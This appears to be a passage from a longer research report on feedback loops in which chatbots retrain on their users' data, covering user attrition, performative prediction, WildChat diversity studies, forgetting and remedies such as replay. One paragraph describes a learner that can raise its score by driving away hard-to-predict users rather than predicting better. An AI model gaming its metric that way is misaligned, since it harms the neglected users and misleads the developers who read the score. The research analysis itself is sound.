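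Often no one can look up the outcome of personal advice. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers would discourage Claude from making people's personal decisions for them. When the reward model chose the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 difficult prompts, it picked answers that did this about as often as random selection would have, so it neither encouraged the behaviour much nor prevented it. For such requests, developers need people who will judge the answers against a written standard and who have the power to stop a release, which OpenAI's testers lacked.

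## Does learning from its own users make a model good at fewer things?

Even a perfect judge can only rate answers to requests that people send. If a chatbot writes good recipes and poor refund letters, its users will probably keep asking it for recipes and go elsewhere for refund letters. The next training set will contain more recipes and fewer refund letters, so the model will improve mainly at recipes, and even fewer people will ask it for refund letters.

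### A loop with two kinds of request

Suppose half of the requests a model receives are for recipes and half are for refund-dispute letters. Users are satisfied with 90% of the recipes and 60% of the letters. Each kind's share of requests in the next round is proportional to its current share times its satisfaction rate. After one round, the ratio of recipes to letters is 0.45 to 0.30, so recipes make up 60% of requests and letters 40%. Each further round multiplies the ratio by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5.

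| Rounds | Recipes | Disputes | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 78% |
| 5 | 88% | 12% | 87% |
| 10 | 98% | 2% | 89% |

The model doesn't change in this calculation. Average satisfaction rises by 14 points only because dissatisfied people stop asking, and a developer who watched only that number would think the model was improving. If the developer also trains on these requests, the gap between the satisfaction rates probably widens and the shares change faster.

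New users slow the decline, because they don't yet know what the model is bad at. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe each group of users with a simple rule:

next number = current number × share who stay + new arrivals

If 100 new people of each kind arrive every round, and 90% of the existing people of one kind and 60% of the other stay, the two groups level off at 100/(1 − 0.9) = 1,000 and 100/(1 − 0.6) = 250 people. Disputes then stop falling at 250/1,250 = 20% of requests.

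That floor is lower if the model gets worse at disputes as they become rarer. In the extreme case, nobody with a dispute stays, and the 100 newcomers make up 9% of requests. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups of equal size that a model initially served equally well. By chance, one group lost slightly more users, so the next model served the other group better. After 500 rounds, almost none of the data came from the group that was served worse, although 1,000 new users from that group had arrived in every round.

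They also analyse a model that predicts a single number for two groups of users, one at −1 and the other at 1. The number could stand for tone, with half the users wanting chatty letters and half formal ones. The model writes to everybody in the average tone its current users want, which is 0 at first. A user at distance *d* from that tone stays with probability e^(−*d*²), so 37% of each group stay. The groups are treated equally at this point, but a small imbalance between them grows by a factor of 3/e, about 1.10, in every round, until the model writes for only one group.

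The balance shifts toward one group because serving it better means serving the other worse. A language model can adapt to each request, writing a formal letter for one person and a chatty one for the next, so it needs to compromise much less. Whether recipes crowd out refund letters therefore depends on how much training on one makes the model worse at the other.

### Models that change their own data

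Two ideas from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) apply to this kind of loop. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that result from using it. A chatbot that is good only at recipes and receives only recipe requests is stable in this sense, since retraining would not change it.

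Stable doesn't mean best. In one of their examples, a model forecasts a coin whose bias depends on a feature *X*, which is 1 or −1, and on the forecast itself. The model's chance of heads is 1/2 + *θX*, and the real chance is

1/2 + (*μ* + *εθ*)*X*

where *ε* is the strength of the model's influence. Retraining replaces *θ* with *μ* + *εθ*. With *μ* = 0.1 and *ε* = 0.25, a model that starts at 0 moves to 0.1, then 0.125, then 0.131, and settles at *μ*/(1 − *ε*), or 0.133. The lowest error is at *μ*/(1 − 2*ε*), or 0.2, because a bolder forecast makes the coin more predictable. Retraining never gets there, since each new model fits only the data that the previous one produced. A chatbot can be stuck in a similar way if better refund letters would have attracted users it has never had.

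Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with one lowest point) and small changes to the model cause small enough changes in the data. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. A language model's loss is not convex, so the guarantee doesn't cover chatbots.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study the learner's incentives in the same loop. Auto-induced distributional shift is when an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs by changing who uses it or what they want. This can be desirable. For example, a system that warns drivers of collisions should make collisions rarer. But a system that has to predict users' clicks can raise its score either by predicting better or by losing the users who are hard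 to predict.

In their simulated news service, readers became more or less loyal depending on their interest in the top article, and seeing a topic always increased their interest in it. After a few hundred steps, the readership typically consisted of a single type of reader. Some drift was certain because the researchers had built it into the simulation. Adding an outer loop that regularly replaced the worst-scoring recommenders with copies of the best gave a more useful result. Accuracy rose faster, but the readership and its interests also shifted faster. A company that keeps whichever chatbot version does best in live tests is running a similar outer loop, even if no single version has a reason to drive users away.

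Rotating the recommenders between separate groups of readers, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, worked in simpler tests but not in the news simulation.

### When people can switch to another model

Specialization may be good for users if they can leave one chatbot for another. Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, give the example of two language models, one better at creative tasks and the other at homework questions, that each attract more of the tasks they already do well. In their theory, an outcome is robustly stable only if each group of users, or each kind of task, goes to a single service. Under mild assumptions, the arrangement with the lowest total error for users is also stable, so services that reach it can stay there.

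Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, consider how well each model would serve everybody and reach a less optimistic conclusion. In their setup, users pick a favourite service out of habit with probability *τ* and the most accurate one otherwise. If *τ* is at least one half, a service can have almost no error on the users who choose it and an arbitrarily large error on the whole population, even when a model exists that would serve everybody well. This happens because a model can't learn to serve people whose data it never gets, and they call it the overspecialization trap.

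The two results are compatible. A recipe chatbot does no harm to people who have a good dispute chatbot to turn to. But it fails regular users who stay with it out of habit when they need help with a dispute, such as one over a broken kettle, as well as a developer who set out to build a general assistant.

### Did users' ideas narrow on WildChat?

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* looks for a related loop in real conversations. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to users, and later learn them back with added confidence. They work out when this makes a false belief permanent. For one model and *N* − 1 users, the condition is

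(*N* − 1) *λ*₁*λ*₂ > 1

where *λ*₁ is how much the model trusts each user and *λ*₂ how much each user trusts the model, with 1 meaning as much as their own evidence. With 100 users, trust just above 0.1 in both directions is enough. The result assumes that nobody allows for hearing their own opinion repeated back to them.

The study used a year of WildChat data, with about 838,000 conversations from 167,062 users, and removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated. The site switched to newer versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 during that year, and three of the switches had enough data to study. If training on users' messages narrows what people talk about, the diversity of conversations should turn downwards when the site switches to a version trained on newer data.

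They had a model extract the concepts in each conversation, 5.4 million in all, and a program arranged these in a tree from general to specific. For two random concepts from a set of messages, they found the smallest branch that contains both. If *T* is the size of the whole tree and *B* the size of that branch, the diversity score is

1 − log(average of *T*/*B*) / log *T*

The score is 1 if every pair is unrelated and 0 if all the concepts are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, a set that stays within one branch of a thousand concepts scores 0.5. A set in which one pair in a thousand is identical and the rest are unrelated also scores 0.5. The score therefore depends heavily on exact repetition, and a single news story could lower it.

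The main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion. The team fitted separate curves before and after each switch and tested for an abrupt change in slope, which gradual changes in who uses the site shouldn't produce. Diversity turned downwards at all three switches, though the last GPT-3.5 switch is ambiguous because diversity rose slightly on one measure (*p* = 0.06).

Over the whole year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5. When Qiu and colleagues counted all concepts and included messages that looked automated, diversity fell for both groups. They suggest that people may have divided their work between the cheaper and the more capable model, but doubt that this explains such a large difference on value-laden concepts.

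The team also followed the most active 1% of users, roughly 180 to 270 people depending on the measure, and controlled for language, time and each person's habits. All six measures fell after version changes, but only two of the falls were statistically significant, and the fall in the main measure narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.07). The six measures also aren't independent tests, because they describe many of the same conversations.

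Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why diversity dropped, and they call for randomized trials. A new model version writes differently and handles different tasks well, which could change what people ask about even without a feedback loop. WildChat's conversations also may not have been used to train the next model. Qiu and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter as long as WildChat resembles GPT's use in general, but WildChat is a poor match for ordinary use. Even if the loop is real, the study doesn't show whether the models became worse at anything, because it measured the ideas in people's messages.

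### Do people bring fewer kinds of request?

Individual users seem to settle into habits. Hicke and Tomlinson divided each Bing Copilot user's active days into quarters and counted the different kinds of task and subject in each. From the first quarter to the last, the counts fell by about 10% to 30% for both occasional and heavy users. On WildChat, less active users instead tried more things over time, but this result is less reliable because the dataset uses hashed addresses to identify users. The newcomers who changed Copilot's overall mix of tasks are an example of the inflow in Hashimoto's rule.

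In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) found that people's phrasing settles even sooner, within a handful of sessions. They analysed about 140,000 WildChat sessions from 7,955 users and separated the wording of each request from its content. Phrases from a person's first sessions came back 5 to 50 times more often than other phrases. People who started with more varied wording also kept using the site for longer, though that may only reflect how interested they were. When users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they began to experiment again. Qiu and colleagues found falls instead, but both studies can be right, because Zhu and colleagues measured how people ask, while Qiu and colleagues measured what they mention.

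Claude's users have recently become more varied as a group. Anthropic (2026) found that the ten most common tasks made up 19% of conversations on its consumer site in February 2026, down from 24% in November. The share had earlier edged up from 23% to 24%. The drop came partly from casual newcomers asking about sport or home maintenance, partly from coding work moving to the API, and partly from students being on holiday. On the API, the top ten tasks rose from 28% of traffic in August 2025 to 33% in February. People who had used Claude for at least six months were slightly less concentrated on the top ten tasks than newer users (20.7% against 22.2%). The loop should produce the opposite pattern, although Anthropic can't observe the people who gave up on Claude.

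Users' requests are fairly varied. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) gave WildChat's requests a diversity score of 0.865, compared with 0.848 and 0.751 for two widely used datasets with feedback from annotators.

There is decent evidence that people stick to what they know, but little that the overall range of requests is shrinking while new users keep arriving. The loop is more likely to appear in a product with a stable group of users, such as a company's internal assistant.

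### How new training damages old skills

A model can lose a skill that users still want. All of its skills share the same parameters, so an update that improves recipes also changes how the model writes letters. If *g*(*z*) · *g*(*z*′), the same product of gradients that measures diversity, is negative for a recipe *z* and a letter *z*′, a training step on the recipe increases the error on the letter. Training steps on letters counteract this, but once the training set no longer contains letters, the damage adds up. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it probably contributed to the fall in telecom scores after the lopsided lessons in Kongsilp's experiments.

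### Keeping old and rare examples

The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes stored older examples into each new round. In the example with recipes and disputes, disputes make up 12% of the requests after five rounds but 29% of everything collected since the start. That higher share comes mostly from the oldest data, so it matters which examples are kept. Kongsilp's models replayed only the 150 most recent training examples each night, which came to about 40 or 50 lessons in the simulated shop. A collection limited to recent examples soon has the same gaps as recent use.

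Theory also supports keeping data from past users. Shekhtman (2024), in *Strategic Usage in a Multi-Learner Setting*, showed that services that retrain only on current users can oscillate indefinitely, but for certain loss functions they are guaranteed to settle if they include past users. In practice, replaying old data can restore a lost behavior with some downside, as it did with FrogNano's tool calls.

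A quota sets a minimum number of training examples for each kind of request, however few people send it. This weakens the link between how common a request is and how much the model improves at it, but someone has to sort the requests and notice which kinds matter.

Hashimoto and colleagues avoid the sorting with distributionally robust optimization, which trains the model for the worst mix of requests within a certain distance of the observed one. In effect, examples the model handles badly get more weight, whichever group they come from. To protect a group that makes up a share *α* of users, that distance has to be

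(1/*α* − 1)²

This value is 16 for a group of 20% and 9,801 for a group of 1%, so protecting very rare requests means preparing for almost any mix of requests. The method also can't distinguish a neglected request from a mislabelled one, since the error is high on both. But in a test where crowdworkers typed with an autocomplete system, it made the minority group more satisfied, and the gap widened more slowly.

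### Smaller and gentler updates

Small adapters such as LoRA limit how much training can change a model. According to Kongsilp's summary of earlier research, models trained with adapters learn less than fully fine-tuned ones but also forget less. Adapters don't prevent forgetting, since Kongsilp still found it in experiments where every model used them. Their clearest advantage is that they leave the original model unchanged, so a developer can remove a bad update completely.

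On-policy training should also do less damage to a model's existing abilities, because it only shifts probabilities among answers the model already gives. The SIGMA experiments offer some support for this. The model lost less science knowledge with reinforcement learning than with fine-tuning, though reinforcement learning weakened its instruction following. This is one comparison on one model, and the two versions also learned from different reward signals. On-policy training can't help with requests that have disappeared from the training data, because the model writes no answers to them.

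### Tests before release, and a way back

A company can also accept that some updates will do damage and try to stop them before release. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automatic Continual Learning*, automated the whole process for a medical model:

1. A model turns medical records into questions and answers, with the reasoning behind each diagnosis.
2. A program removes short and repetitive answers.
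3. A small copy of the system, called the proxy, helps to select the examples worth learning from.
4. The deployed model trains on these examples while it keeps serving users.
5. The new version replaces the old one only if it does better in an automatic test. The system keeps earlier versions so that it can return to them.
6. The proxy trains on the same data, so its next selection takes into account what the model has just learned.

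The selection in step 3 uses perplexity, the measure of how hard a text is to predict. For each example, the proxy computes

perplexity of the answer given the question / perplexity of the answer alone

and the system keeps examples that score below 1 but above a minimum. Lin and colleagues describe a high score as a sign that the answer depends on the question, but it means the opposite. If an answer has a perplexity of 10 alone and 9 with the question, the question hardly helped, and the score is 0.9. The filter makes more sense as a test of what the model still finds hard. After training on similar cases, the perplexity with the question might fall to 4 and the score to 0.4, and the system would then skip such examples as redundant.

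The system got better results than training on the full dataset while using 66.7% less data and computation. But the filter works against replay because it removes what the model already knows, including examples that would have maintained its old skills. The experiment also provides little evidence about the feedback loop between a model and its users, since its questions came from medical records rather than conversations.

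A test before release catches only what it covers, and comparing each version with the one before can miss a slow decline. If the rule allows each skill to drop by up to one point per release, twenty releases could all pass while the score for writing refund letters falls by twenty points. At Cursor's pace of several versions a day, that could take about a week. The developer should also compare every release with a fixed older version and score rare tasks separately. Returning to the previous version helps with a sudden failure, but after a slow decline the developer would have to go back much further and lose the improvements made since.

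### Can generated tasks fill the gaps?

If 20,000 of the 100,000 examples in a training set are generated and spread evenly over 1,000 kinds of task, every kind gets at least 20 examples, however rarely users ask for it. The list of kinds has to come from a source other than current use, such as old logs, topic lists or requests that people send to other services.

Narang and colleagues tested a mixture of this sort. Before live training, a model collects examples labelled by rival models, then learns from these and its own users together. In simulations with real data on film ratings, census records and product reviews, ordinary training left some models with poor accuracy, and the mixture fixed this. Narang and colleagues also proved that the method limits a model's error on the whole population if the rivals are good enough, for instance if they include a known market leader or most of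 them do well overall. Copying rivals' answers won't help with refund disputes if all the rivals handle them badly.

These experiments used simple prediction models, not language models. The closest results for language models, such as Yu and colleagues' gains from prompts generated from WildChat, come from a single round. Tasks generated from users' prompts also mostly cover what users already send. Testing the loop would require retraining a language model over several rounds on a mixture of generated and real requests while users join and leave.

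Too much generated data could also cause problems. A survey of later research, also called *Performative Prediction* (2023), reports a proof that retraining converges if a small enough share of the new data comes from earlier models.

Better refund letters also don't bring back the people who left. Suppose generated tasks raise satisfaction with the letters from 60% to 90% after the fifth round. Without new users, both kinds of request then shrink at the same rate, so the split stays at 88 to 12. With 100 new users of each kind per round, the number of people with disputes climbs from 250 back towards 1,000, but takes about seven rounds to get halfway.
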